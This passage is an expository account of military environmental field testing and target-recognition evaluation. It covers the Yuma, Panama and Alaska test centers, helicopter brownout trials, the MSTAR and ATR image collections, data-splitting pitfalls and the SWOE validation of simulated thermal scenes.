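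When something breaks, the tester writes an incident report that lists any environmental condition that caused or worsened the fault. This takes judgment because more than one condition may be involved. Evaluators then compare the results with the criteria and with results from other sites. The Panama team had data from Yuma and Alaska, and from tracked vehicles the center had tested decades earlier.

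Soldiers spent two months testing the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2018, with the Army Operational Test Command in charge. *Black Jack brigade and USAOTC completes testing of new armored vehicle* (Petry, 2018) describes the command as the Army's only independent operational tester. The Army was still running reliability tests at Yuma in July 2021, according to *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle undergoes rigorous testing at Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2021), although operational tests come last in the textbook sequence.

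### How well nature beats the laboratory for machinery

Ernie Hugh, technical director of the tropic center, is more moderate than the proving ground, which claims that nothing can duplicate outdoor testing. He says that modeling is useful, but that testing in the tropics has repeatedly exposed critical failures and design faults.

The best evidence for his view is a test of radios. The manufacturer or the Army had already tested them in chambers and found that they resisted water and humidity, but after six months outdoors in Panama, only one of five transmitters worked. In another test, a Humvee was supposed to spend a year in a cage at Breakwater to show what happens to vehicles on a ship's deck. It stopped working after a month, and after three months it was leaking heavily and its brake pads would not release. Mel Nickell, who manages the center's support contract, told Henderson that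 some vehicles that break down after 100 or 150 kilometers at other centers last only 30 in the tropics.

With only five radios, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 28 to 99 percent. The chamber tests may also have been much shorter than six months, or left out salt and mold, in which case a longer chamber test with salt and mold might have found some of the same faults. A fair comparison would split one batch of radios between a chamber and the forest for the same length of time.

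The centers combine outdoor and chamber testing. Yuma has a chamber that runs from −65 to 160 °F, with an opening through which crews can fire artillery, and a machine that blows sand at up to 60 miles an hour. For the AMPV's mortar tests, staff brought some of the rounds to a set temperature and carried them to the gun just before firing. In Alaska, testers may use chamber data to supplement the outdoor results but not to replace them.

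So the claim is strong for corrosion, mud and other effects that take months or several simultaneous stresses to develop, but weaker for a single stress such as low temperature.

### When the item is a sensor or a learned model

To score a detector, a test team needs ground truth for every frame. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 in an hour, too many to label by hand in the field. One solution is to put satellite receivers on the target vehicles and the camera, then calculate where each target should appear in each frame.

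The clocks have to agree closely for this to work. A vehicle at 30 miles an hour moves 13.4 meters every second, so a half-second error misplaces it by 6.7 meters, roughly its own length. The calculation also doesn't account for a bush blocking the view, so someone still has to check a sample of the images. The 36,000 frames come from the same hour of weather, so they provide far less evidence than 36,000 independent frames would.

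The weather record needs more detail too. The Army's 2015 list of common instruments for cold-region vehicle tests has no visibility meter, although testers can add one. An older procedure, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Desert Environmental Testing of Armament & Individual Weapons* (1969), is closer to what is needed. Testers camouflaged a weapon and placed it on four kinds of desert ground, from bare pavement to loose sand. Observers at 500, 1,000 and 3,000 meters judged how well it was hidden, and the team recorded dust and haze, cloud cover and the height of the sun. If a detector replaced the observers, this would be a respectable recognition test of 12 combinations of ground and distance, though it would still need a count of false alarms, its main omission.

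Test teams can also change the scene they are measuring. Ice fog consists of suspended ice particles and forms naturally at about −40°. The U.S. Army Developmental Test Command's *Cold Regions Environmental Considerations* (2009) notes that it can form at higher temperatures over a convoy or a firing gun, where the air holds extra moisture. A generator parked upwind could therefore put fog in a sensor's image while the weather station records clear air. Snow and frozen ground also change how objects appear to infrared and millimeter-wave sensors, so a thermal target that was easy to find in autumn may need a new baseline in January.

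Software needs different treatment from hardware. The cold-region procedure calls for testing vehicles with current software updates, which makes sense if the aim is to assess what soldiers will receive. But if a developer installs a new detector halfway through a four-week campaign, on the day of the first snow, nobody can tell whether the snow or the software caused a change in the score. The team has to freeze the version or rerun some of the earlier trials after each update. Updates also cause a problem after the campaign, because the Army's safety confirmation for a vehicle stays valid indefinitely only while its configuration remains unchanged, and retraining a model changes the configuration.

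Keeping test data from the developer goes against the centers' usual purpose. Nelson presents the sites as places where developers can find faults early and fix them cheaply. A center can test a redesigned bracket on the same road that cracked the original, but recordings used to train a detector can no longer serve as an independent test of it. The center could release some of the data for repairs and keep the rest sealed. The sealed data should preferably come from different days and places than the released data, since neighboring frames are nearly identical.

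Deciding which tests to repeat is also harder for learned systems. The 1969 rule of repeating only the tests whose results should change is workable for an engine, because engineers know, for example, that oil thickens in the cold. The lane-detection results described earlier suggest that developers of learned systems often can't predict which results will change.

The centers' recent articles describe facilities for perception systems more than test results. In April 2026 Henderson listed counter-drone work and sensors among the tropic center's capabilities, but the recent tests that Nickell mentioned were of vehicles and small arms. In 2025 Schauer quoted an Army official who expected cheaper and more mature unmanned vehicles to bring work to Yuma. Neither article gives a score for a detector or an autonomous vehicle.

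### Helicopters in dust, fog and snow

Brownout occurs when a helicopter landing on dry soil raises enough dust to hide the ground from its pilot. Loose snow can cause a similar whiteout. In 2016 and 2017 the Army took a Black Hawk helicopter to three countries to test sensors, displays and flight controls for such conditions. *Degraded Visual Environment Mitigation Program NATO Flight Trials*, by Fujizawa, Szoboszlay and colleagues, describes a system that combined lidar, radar and a thermal camera with stored terrain data to draw the scene for the pilot. The paper does not mention a learned model, but testing one would pose many of the same problems.

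The first trials took place in dust and smoke at Yuma in September 2016. Fujizawa and colleagues report 76 brownout landings, on average 6.4 feet from the intended point. *Degraded Visual Environment Mitigation (DVE-M) Program, Yuma 2016 Flight Trials in Brownout* (2017) reports 64 landings and an average of 5.8 feet, perhaps because it covers only the heaviest dust. According to both, false returns kept the team from using the sensors to guide the aircraft around obstacles. The landing accuracy is therefore better evidence of how well the displays and flight controls worked than of how well the perception system did.

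The U.S. Army's *Degraded visual environment researchers conduct milestone testing* described a plan for February 2017 to test in rain and fog in Germany, then in snow and whiteout in Switzerland. The other countries brought their own equipment and expertise. Rotor & Wing International lists a Swiss Air Force EC635 and a German Aerospace Center EC135 alongside the Black Hawk, and a British team ran tests on the ground. At Manching, the German military's flight-test center set up poles, wires, a fence, an old helicopter and an armored carrier in a field 100 meters on a side. Because the team knew what was there, it could tell which objects each sensor missed.

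The weather was mostly clear during the three weeks at Manching. The Black Hawk encountered moderate and heavy fog on one flight and light rain on the last day. In Switzerland, there was light whiteout on the first two flights, but then rain left a crust of ice on the snow, which ended the whiteout. The team found more loose snow near a glacier, but there were few obstacles there for the sensors to detect.

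| Condition | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Blocked | Unaffected | Reduced |
| Rain | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Whiteout | Blocked | Unaffected | Blocked |

Most of these results are believable despite the small number of flights, because they are consistent with the physics. Fujizawa and colleagues caution that they could not keep adjusting the sensors to each condition, so a better-tuned system might perform better. The radar, though described as "unaffected", detected a control tower through heavy fog in so little detail that the tower was hard to recognize.

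The team had arrived in Germany with a new method of combining the sensor data, but it made the picture worse, so they went back to the one used at Yuma. This also made the results from the two places easier to compare. The Black Hawk then needed skis for the Swiss snow, and these pressed on the landing gear enough to trigger the switches that signal to the flight computer that the aircraft has landed. The switches stayed on in flight, so the team had to disable the function that automatically reduces lift after touchdown.

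## The 1980s and 1990s: field collections of target imagery

The helicopter trials tested one set of sensors in whatever weather occurred. Military laboratories have also collected images in the field for others to use. A crew takes vehicles to a test range, records them from many directions with a camera or radar, and labels the recordings. Developers can then use the recordings for years to train and test recognition software. In 2026, researchers were still working with radar images of tanks from 1995.

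Much of the early software was meant to help a person search for targets. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, review ten years of Army research, most of it on programs of this kind. A program might draw a box around each warm object on a hillside and leave the pilot to decide which were vehicles.

### How a crew makes a collection

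The crew needs real vehicles, and foreign tanks can be hard to borrow. It surveys the positions of the sensor and the vehicles so that the distance is known for every image. It also has to decide whether each vehicle should be cold, idling or recently driven. *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020) describes the holdings of the Eglin Signature Data Center, an Air Force repository in Florida, which include images of vehicles in all three states. The last two look different in thermal images because driving heats the wheels or tracks as well as the engine.

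To record every side of a vehicle, the crew can park it at a series of headings (72 for a full turn in 5-degree steps), or a driver can circle while the camera runs. Several sensors may share one line of sight, so that thermal and visible images show the same view at the same moment. Recording continues day and night because sunlight heats some surfaces more than others. A weather station runs throughout, and the crew usually calibrates the thermal camera against a surface of known temperature so that pixel brightness can be converted to temperature.

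For a thermal image, one of the most useful entries in the log is the temperature difference between the vehicle and the ground behind it:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{vehicle}} - T_{\text{background}}$$

A vehicle stands out when this number is far above or below zero. It is usually positive for a running tank on a cool night and may be negative for a parked one surrounded by hot sand.

Ten vehicles in three states, at 72 headings, nine distances and two times of day, make

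$$10 \times 3 \times 72 \times 9 \times 2 = 38{,}880$$

combinations. The headings multiply the total more than anything else, and they cost very little, since a driver can go through all 72 in half a minute. A second season would only double the total, but the crew would have to bring ten vehicles back to the same place six months later. Collections therefore tend to have a great many angles and very few kinds of weather.

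Harr (1991), in *Training image collection at CECOM's Center for Night Vision and Electro-Optics*, writes that a field collection tries to sample target type, contrast, background, viewing angle and distance, but acknowledges that real-world variability limits the result. To compensate, the Army center added images from a terrain board, an indoor scale model of a landscape.

### A detector from California in Arizona and Michigan

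In the early 1990s the Army collected thermal images for the Comanche, a scout helicopter that it later canceled. Chan and Nasrabadi (1997), in *Automatic Target Recognition Using Wavelet-Based Vector Quantization*, list the collection sites as Fort Hunter-Liggett in California, Yuma in Arizona, and Grayling in Michigan. The images show hot and cold vehicles, by day and night, in winter and summer. Chan and Nasrabadi's program sorted small cutouts of the images into ten types of target. They warn that the identification of the training images might be unreliable.

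The Army Research Laboratory later used the collection to test a detector across sites. *Automated Target Acquisition for the DEMO III Program* (Der, Chan and colleagues, 2002) describes the detector, which was intended for robot vehicles that would assist Army scouts. The researchers developed it on 1,225 images taken at Fort Hunter-Liggett in April 1992, each showing one or two vehicles on hilly, wooded ground. The camera had a narrow field of view of about 1.75 degrees, or 61 meters across at 2 kilometers. The ground truth for each image gave each vehicle's center, type, heading and distance, and the camera's downward angle. The researchers then tested the detector on images taken at Yuma in July and Grayling in August of the same year, without training it on any images from either site.

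The detector calculates seven features at every point in the image. The most important is the brightest pixel inside a rectangle about 7 meters wide and 3 meters high, roughly the size of a vehicle, because an engine or exhaust pipe is often the hottest thing in view. Others measure contrast with the surroundings, or look for the straight edges typical of manufactured objects. The program expresses each feature $F_m$ as a number of standard deviations $\sigma_m$ above its average $\mu_m$ in that image, and adds the results with fixed weights $w_m$:

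$$G = \sum_m w_m \, \frac{F_m - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

The detector marks the points with the highest totals as detections. In a cool wood, a hot exhaust pipe is far above the average. In the desert in July, many patches of ground appeared hotter than the vehicles, and the detector did much worse at Yuma than on its training images. The images from Grayling, taken in milder temperatures, were about as easy as those from California. Der and colleagues plot detections against false alarms but do not state rates in the text.

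They conclude that the detector is not sensitive to the background used in training. The Grayling result supports this, but the Yuma result has two possible explanations. July images of the desert may be hard for any detector, or the weights chosen in California may have been wrong for Arizona. Testing a version trained at Yuma on other Yuma images would help distinguish between them, since a high score would suggest that the California weights were the problem, and a low score that the desert images are hard.

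The three sets also differ in place and month, so the test can't separate the effect of the desert from the effect of July. None of the three dates is in winter, although the full collection has winter images.

A companion program classified each target after the detector found it. Der and colleagues trained it on images from other sources, including different sensors, and tested it on 109 images from Fort Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania. It classified 65 of them correctly, or 59.6 percent. Two of its four classes were plywood boards with heating panels, which had only 14 and 22 training images, compared with 1,239 and 2,080 for the two real vehicles. Without a score on images like those used in training, it is impossible to tell how much of the error came from the new site and how much from the uneven training set. Fort Indiantown Gap was still a good test site because the Army planned to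 demonstrate the robot vehicles there.

### MSTAR and its operating conditions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced the best-known collection, a set of radar images called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). The sensor was a synthetic aperture radar, which sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. The resulting resolution of about one foot is enough to show a tank's outline and some of its parts.

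*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes two MSTAR collection sessions, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and the other at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The public part of MSTAR has 17,096 small images, each centered on a target. They show ten types of vehicle, mostly Soviet-designed tanks, armored carriers and guns, along with a truck, a bulldozer and a metal test object. It also has 100 larger scenes without targets, in which a screening program picked out 1,160 spots that looked somewhat like vehicles.

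Developers test a recognition system under standard or extended operating conditions. Operating conditions are the settings of the target, sensor and environment. Under standard conditions, the test images show the same individual vehicles in the same configuration as the training images, but at a slightly different depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar points. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) gives the usual division, with 3,671 training images taken at 17 degrees and 3,203 test images at 15 degrees.

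Extended conditions depart further from the training set. The radar may look down more steeply. The tank may be a different version of the same model, carry extra fuel barrels or reactive armor, or have its turret turned or a hatch open. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) includes one such test, in which the program trains on three types of vehicle with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and must then recognize them at 15, 30 and 45 degrees.

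A little geometry explains why the standard test is so much gentler. A vehicle blocks the radar beam and leaves a dark shadow on the ground behind it. On flat ground, the length of the shadow depends on the vehicle's height $h$ and the depression angle $\theta$:

$$\text{shadow length} = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

| Depression angle | Use | Shadow of a vehicle 2.3 meters high |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | Training | 7.5 m |
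| 15° | Standard test | 8.6 m |
| 30° | Extended test | 4.0 m |
| 45° | Extended test | 2.3 m |

The shadow is about a meter longer in the standard test images than in the training images, and at 45 degrees it is less than a third of its training length. The vehicle's own echoes also change with the angle.

The extended conditions were central to the original program. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) contrast two ways of recognizing a target. A system can compare a new image with a library of measured examples, but then it can handle only the conditions in the library. Or it can use a computer model of each vehicle to predict what the radar would record in a given situation, and compare the image with that. MSTAR's developers were working on the predictive approach, which can handle a turned turret without retraining. Most of today's learned classifiers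 depend on examples, so they are also limited by the conditions those examples cover, though they can generalize somewhat beyond their training images.

Even the extended tests cover few individual vehicles and little environmental variation. According to the list in Wise and colleagues, eight of the ten vehicle types are represented by a single vehicle, so a program that recognizes "the BTR-70" has processed images of only one BTR-70. The list of operating conditions has many entries for the target and several for the radar, but only one for the environment, which records which of the two sessions an image came from. Wise and colleagues assumed that the session made no significant difference and did not use it to divide the data. The sessions took place in Alabama in September and northern Florida in November, so they included no snow or frozen ground. Each individual vehicle appears at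 only one of the sites, so the data can't show how the same tank would look at both.

Wise and colleagues used MSTAR to pose a problem closer to military use. A program starts with 72 images of a single T-72 tank and 72 of easy background, then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each. The missions vary the tank versions, vehicle types, backgrounds and lookalikes, but not the season. After each answer, the program receives the correct one and can adjust itself. This assumes a human analyst who never makes a mistake, a simplification that Wise and colleagues acknowledge.

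MSTAR has nonetheless remained the usual benchmark. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key academic benchmark of the past three decades that is still challenging. The extended tests may still be challenging, but the standard one probably is not. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found that researchers had invented many of their own versions of the standard and extended tests.

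A more serious problem is that a program may not need the vehicle at all. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* reports that some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden, so they must have used clues in the background. This can happen if a crew records each vehicle on its own patch of ground, because the texture of the grass then identifies the vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) proposes changing the training procedure to reduce this reliance on the background. Developers can check for the problem fairly easily by blanking out the vehicle in every image and rerunning the whole experiment. If the score stays well above chance, part of the original score came from the background.

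### From 99.6 percent to 37.7 percent

The Army's night-vision laboratory used much the same design for a later collection, the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database. The laboratory recorded it in 2006, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). SENSIAC, an earlier distributor, announced the database's unlimited public release in August 2008. The targets in its desert scenes are people and ten types of military and civilian equipment, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and a towed gun.

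*Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reports 189 videos from a midwave infrared camera and 97 from a visible-light camera. Each has 1,800 frames, for a total of about 340,000 infrared images and 175,000 visible ones. The distances range from 1 to 5 kilometers in 500-meter steps. The vehicle drives two full circles in each video, according to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020). DSIAC, the military information center that now distributes the database, supplies ground truth, weather records, photographs of the targets and calculated temperature differences between target and background.

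This collection is well documented, but most of its size comes from repetition. It has one daytime and one nighttime infrared video of each vehicle at each distance, and none from another season. The commercial cameras of 2006 also recorded little detail at long range, which is partly why *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* uses only the videos from 1 to 2 kilometers.

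In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) adapted YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, to find and name two military and two civilian vehicles in the database's infrared images. They trained it on 8,064 images taken by day and night from distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometers. They then compared its performance on a matched test set of 2,304 other images from the same distances with its performance on an unmatched set of 2,880 images from 3 kilometers.

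Their measure was mean average precision. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Average precision summarizes a detector's precision as its confidence threshold falls and its recall rises, and mean average precision is the mean of this value over the four vehicles.

| Detector | Same distances as training | 3 kilometers |
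|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv5 | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| Adapted version | 99.6% | 37.7% |

The tank did best at the longer distance, at 62.2 percent, while the pickup fell to 16.3 percent. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank was easier to find because it was larger and hotter. Their abstract reports only the 99.6 percent figure.

The drop is surprising, because a vehicle at 3 kilometers looks only a sixth narrower than it does at 2.5 kilometers. Safdar and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller targets, the loss of detail and the change in background. Another likely cause is that the matched test was too easy. The image counts work out to 720 per vehicle at each distance, which must come from two videos, one by day and one by night. The training and test images for the matched score therefore come from the same recordings, while the 3-kilometer images come from recordings not used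 in training.

A developer could use the existing data to distinguish between the two explanations by training on the videos from 1, 1.5 and 2.5 kilometers and testing on those from 2 kilometers. The test distance would fall within the training range, but the recordings would be new. A score near 99 percent would point to distance as the cause, while a score near 40 percent would suggest that the detector had mostly memorized its training videos.

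This version of YOLOv5 has about seven million parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model trained on more varied images might lose less performance at 3 kilometers, but that would not make the matched test more informative.

### Why random splits flatter a model

Suppose a developer takes 360 evenly spaced images from a one-minute video of a vehicle driving two circles. Neighboring images are a sixth of a second apart, and the vehicle turns 2 degrees between them. The same bushes stand behind it, and the same parts of the hull are warm. If the developer assigns images at random, with a share $t$ going into the training set, the chance that a test image has at least one training image among its $k$ nearest neighbors on each side is

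$$P = 1 - (1 - t)^{2k}$$

With 70 percent of the images in training, the chance that at least one of a test image's two immediate neighbors is in the training set is 91 percent. For the nearest two on each side, it is over 99 percent. Almost every test image therefore has a near-copy in the training set, so a model can score well by memorizing the training images. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent images that would carry as much information, is also much smaller than the number of files.

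MSTAR's standard test has a milder form of the same weakness. Most of its vehicles have about 299 training images spread over all headings, or one every 1.2 degrees. A typical test image therefore differs from a training image of the same vehicle by less than a degree in heading and 2 degrees in depression angle.

The remedy is to group the images by recording, day or site, then place each whole group in either the training set or the test set. The best grouping depends on the intended use. A split by day suits a camera that will guard one gate for years, because the background will stay the same while the weather and the vehicles change. For a helicopter that may go anywhere, the test images should come from a site that is not in the training set.

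Splitting images by day can fall short even when done properly. For another part of the robot-vehicle program, Der and colleagues used training and test images taken on different days at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. They noted that the backgrounds were still similar because the test area is rather uniform. The split kept near-identical frames from appearing in both sets, but the researchers could learn very little from it about how the software would perform in a forest or a town.

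With three sites, as in the Comanche collection, a developer can train on two and test on the third, repeating this until each site has been the test site. Reporting all three scores is better than reporting only their average. Three scores are still very few for predicting performance at a fourth site, and some of the drop in scores compared with a random split may occur because each model has less training data.

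MSTAR cannot support this kind of test for most of its classes. Eight types are represented by only one vehicle, and each vehicle was at only one site, so leaving out a site would remove every training image of some types. To allow the test, the crew would have had to take the same vehicles to both sites. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation*, report that the program gained a more mature understanding of independence in evaluation, but by then both public sessions were over.

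### Wider scenes, longer records

Researchers still use the old collections partly because outsiders can get them. According to Knight, much of the Eglin center's data is classified, and a contractor needs a government sponsor to request any of it. Safdar and colleagues blame confidentiality for the shortage of large, labeled infrared collections of military vehicles. A university researcher may have little choice but to use tank images from 1995 or desert videos from 2006.

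Newer collections fill some of the gaps. A Chinese radar collection from 2025 has 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of scene, whereas MSTAR has ten types on grass. Vehicles in the Chinese collection also appear at random positions in the image, so a program can't rely on the target being in the middle.

Another collection covers a full cycle of seasons, which the others do not. Researchers set up an infrared sensor in front of a field of mixed vegetation containing three painted metal objects as stand-ins for tanks. They took a measurement about every six minutes, almost continuously, for more than a year, by day and night, in rain and many other atmospheric conditions. A developer can train on some months and test on others with the same scene, which would isolate the effect of season and weather much better than the Comanche images can. But the collection can't replace one with real vehicles,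 because it shows only three objects in one field, with no engine heat and no change in orientation.

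## Since the 1990s: checking simulated scenes against field imagery

Bringing vehicles back to a range for every season is expensive, so in fiscal year 1989 the Department of Defense began a program to calculate images of them instead. Engineers would enter descriptions of the terrain, vehicles and weather, and a computer would calculate what a thermal camera should record. They still needed field images to check the calculated ones.

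### How a computer makes a thermal image

*Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement (SWOE) Program Joint Test and Evaluation Program* (Welsh, 1992) describes a method that first lays polygons of grass, soil or road over a grid of ground heights, then adds trees and vehicles, each typically made of 3,000 to 20,000 small triangles. The surfaces also need material properties, such as how much sunlight they reflect and how easily heat flows through them.

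The next step is to find each surface's temperature. *Analysis of Road Temperature Prediction* treats the surface as a layer with no mass, so the heat flowing in must equal the heat flowing out. Leaving out melting, freezing and radiation from neighboring objects, the balance is

$$(1-\alpha)S + \varepsilon L_{\downarrow} = \varepsilon\sigma T^4 + H + E + G$$

On the left, $S$ is the sunlight reaching the surface, $\alpha$ (the albedo) is the share it reflects, and $L_{\downarrow}$ is infrared radiation from the sky. On the right, $\varepsilon\sigma T^4$ is the radiation that a surface at temperature $T$ gives off, where $\sigma$ is a physical constant and the emissivity $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of this radiation to that of a perfect radiator at the same temperature. The surface also loses heat to the air ($H$), through evaporation ($E$) and into the ground ($G$). At night the ground gives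 back heat it stored during the day, so the computer has to calculate forward through the earlier weather to the time of the image.

A small error in one input can seriously distort a simulated image. Suppose the simulated dry soil reflects 25 percent of sunlight, but the real soil reflects 35 percent. In sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, the simulated soil absorbs 100 watts too many. If it loses about 20 watts more for each degree it warms, it will be 5 °C too hot. A truck that is really 5 °C warmer than the ground would then be invisible in the simulated image.

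The computer converts the temperatures to infrared radiation, adds what each surface reflects from the sun and sky, and accounts for the air between the scene and the camera. If the air transmits 60 percent of the radiation, a difference of 5 °C appears as about 3 °C at the camera. Welsh's method calculates only the radiation reaching the sensor, so a separate sensor model has to add the camera's blur, noise and digital rounding. Visible-light simulation follows much the same steps but can skip the heat balance, because an ordinary camera records reflected light.

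### A hundred inputs, ten required measurements

The method used over a hundred inputs, but Welsh considered only about a tenth of them essential to measure at each field test. The main ones were as follows.

| | Crew must measure | Crew may measure, or engineers estimate | Computer uses default values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Air pressure, temperature, humidity, wind speed and direction, rate and type of precipitation | Visibility | |
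| Sky | Amount and type of low cloud | Higher clouds, sunlight, infrared radiation from the sky | |
| Soil | Type of soil in the top layer | Thickness and density of layers | Albedo, emissivity, heat capacity, thermal conductivity |
| Grass and crops | | Height, share of ground covered | Condition, absorption of sunlight, emissivity |

The last column lists properties that Welsh judged impractical to measure in the field. Several of them, including the albedo from the example above, appear directly in the heat balance. The plan is inconsistent on this point, since its separate list of ground-truth measurements includes albedo and emissivity.

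Crews can't measure everything, so they need to know which errors matter most. Rankin-Parobek, Salvaggio and colleagues (1993), in *Instrumentation and procedures for validation of synthetic infrared image generation models*, combined field measurements with calculations of how errors pass through the model to the final image. If soil albedo caused most of the error at a desert site, for instance, the crew could bring an instrument to measure it and use cloud observations from a nearby airport.

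### Grayling and Yuma again

The Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement (SWOE) program involved all the armed services and DARPA. A "smart weapon" finds its own target, and Welsh reports that most of those in development had performed unpredictably when conditions changed. Testers usually flew the sensor over a few vehicles in fairly easy surroundings. Hardaway (1994), in *The Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement (SWOE) Program*, thought it highly unlikely that field tests across the full range of conditions would ever be affordable. The validation effort itself had a budget of about $34 million over three years.

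Welsh chose to study two sites thoroughly rather than many briefly. Grayling, Michigan, represented Europe, and Yuma represented southwest Asia. He scheduled most of the main tests for changes of season, when leaves fall or the ground freezes and thaws. He also wanted the tests to include thermal crossover, the time of day when a vehicle and its background reach the same temperature. A midwinter test at Grayling had only second priority.

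The first tests took place at Grayling in September and October 1992 and at Yuma in the spring of 1993, followed by another at Grayling in 1994. Aircraft were to carry thermal cameras and radar over the site while instruments on the ground recorded the weather every minute. Engineers then entered the recorded conditions into the simulation and generated a scene to compare with the real image.

The records contained almost no data on soil properties, so anyone who later used them to test a soil model had to assume typical values for sandy ground. During the first Grayling test, the instrument that measured clouds at night also reached only a few kilometers up, so it probably missed higher clouds.

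Bleiweiss, Rollins and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of real infrared scenes acquired for SWOE JT&E*, used measures of texture and of how brightness varies at different scales rather than comparing the images pixel by pixel, which would have been too strict. A simulated bush one pixel to the left of the real one produces errors along both edges but makes no difference to a detector. The researchers treated continuous ground such as grass and dirt separately from distinct objects such as trees and bushes.

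*Smart weapons operability enhancement synthetic scene generation process* (Koenig, Welsh and Wilson, 1995) describes the method as validated at both sites in two infrared bands. The original plan had also included millimeter-wave radar, for which the models were less mature. But *Texture generation for use in synthetic infrared scenes* (Ota, Rollins and Bleiweiss, 1996) reports that experience in the program had shown that the scenes needed more faithful texture.

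These two judgments are compatible, because a heat balance can give a good average temperature for a patch of grass without predicting which tufts are warmer than others. The engineers filled in that detail with texture patterns for each type of surface. Errors in those patterns might not matter for estimating how well a tank stands out on average, but they could matter a great deal for false alarms, because detectors mistake small warm patches for vehicles.

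The plan was also partly circular. Welsh intended to use simulated scenes to estimate how much conditions vary, then use those estimates to decide what to measure in the field. This is an efficient way to choose among effects that the model includes, but if the model left out an effect, the simulated scenes would give the crew no reason to look for it.

### The Master Environmental Reference Sites

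About 15 years later, an Army-funded project began measuring some of the soil properties for which SWOE had used default values. It planned a network of instrumented stations called Master Environmental Reference Sites. In *Developing Science-Based Testing*, McDonald, Spears and colleagues (2012) proposed testing and validating sensors at these sites, whose data would eventually be available online. The measurements were also meant to support the Virtual Proving Ground, a computer model of the test range.

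*Global Military Operating Environments (GMOE) Phase I* (McDonald, Caldwell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the project had set up seven stations by the time it ended in September 2012. Three were at Yuma, two in Nevada and northern California, one at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia and one in Panama. The 2012 proposal had also named Fort Greely in Alaska and Schofield Barracks in Hawaii, but neither is among the seven.

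At one Yuma station, each soil probe had three needles 1.5 centimeters long and 6 millimeters apart. One needle emitted a heat pulse, and the other two recorded when it arrived and how it faded, which shows how well the soil conducts and stores heat. These properties change with moisture, so a single default value can't represent them, and repeating the measurement after rain shows how much they change.

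The main purpose was to help find buried bombs. At another Yuma station, researchers buried a 155-millimeter artillery shell and used a thermal camera to compare the surface above it with undisturbed soil. Such data are very useful for checking calculated soil temperatures at one spot, but less useful for checking a whole scene, because that also requires images of vegetation and vehicles over a wide area.

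McDonald and colleagues intended the stations to run for more than ten years. It is unclear whether any did, or whether the planned online database opened. In *YPG partners to conduct environmental research at all three test sites*, Gilbert (2024) reports another research partnership covering the desert, arctic and tropical centers, so the need for such measurements has continued.

### Three tests of a simulator

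How good simulated images must be depends on their use. The least demanding test is whether their pixel statistics, such as the average and spread of their brightness, match those of real images. A more useful test is whether a detector makes errors at the same rate on both. A third is whether detectors, or weather conditions, rank in the same order on simulated images as on real ones.

A simulator can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Here are two invented strips of ground, each 12 pixels long and containing no vehicle.

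| Strip | Temperature of each pixel, °C |
|---|---|
| Real | 20, 20, **30, 30**, 20, 20, 20, 20, **30, 30**, 20, 20 |
| Simulated | 20, 30, 20, 20, 30, 20, 20, 30, 20, 20, 30, 20 |

The real and simulated strips each have eight pixels at 20 °C and four at 30 °C, so their averages, spreads and histograms are identical. A detector that reports a vehicle wherever two neighboring pixels reach 30 °C would raise two false alarms on the real strip, where the warm pixels lie together as they would on a sunlit boulder, and none on the simulated one. If a real vehicle stood nearby and the detector found it in both cases, recall would be 100 percent, but precision would be 33 percent on the real strip and 100 percent on the simulated one.

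The texture measures that Bleiweiss and colleagues used would reveal this fault, because they measure how pixels relate to one another, but they could miss other faults. The direct check is to run the detector on matched real and simulated scenes and count its errors. How realistic the simulated scenes must be depends on the detector and the ground, and cluttered ground usually requires more realism.

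The Army's night-vision laboratory used human observers to make this kind of comparison. *Comparison of ID performance using real and synthetic imagery* describes how trained observers identified targets in real thermal images and in images from a simulator called Paint the Night. Engineers had set the simulator's parameters using data from the real sensors. The results apply to human observers, but a learned detector may rely on details that people ignore.

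Matching error rates and matching rankings are separate achievements. In the following invented example, three detectors go through a field test and two simulators.

| Detector | Missed in the field | Missed in simulator 1 | Missed in simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| B | 24% | 9% | 21% |
| C | 40% | 18% | 41% |

Simulator 1 is much too easy but ranks the detectors correctly, so a buyer could use it to choose detector A. The buyer couldn't use it to check whether a detector misses fewer than 25 percent of vehicles, because C would wrongly pass. Simulator 2 is never off by more than three percentage points and would correctly reject C, but it wrongly ranks B ahead of A.

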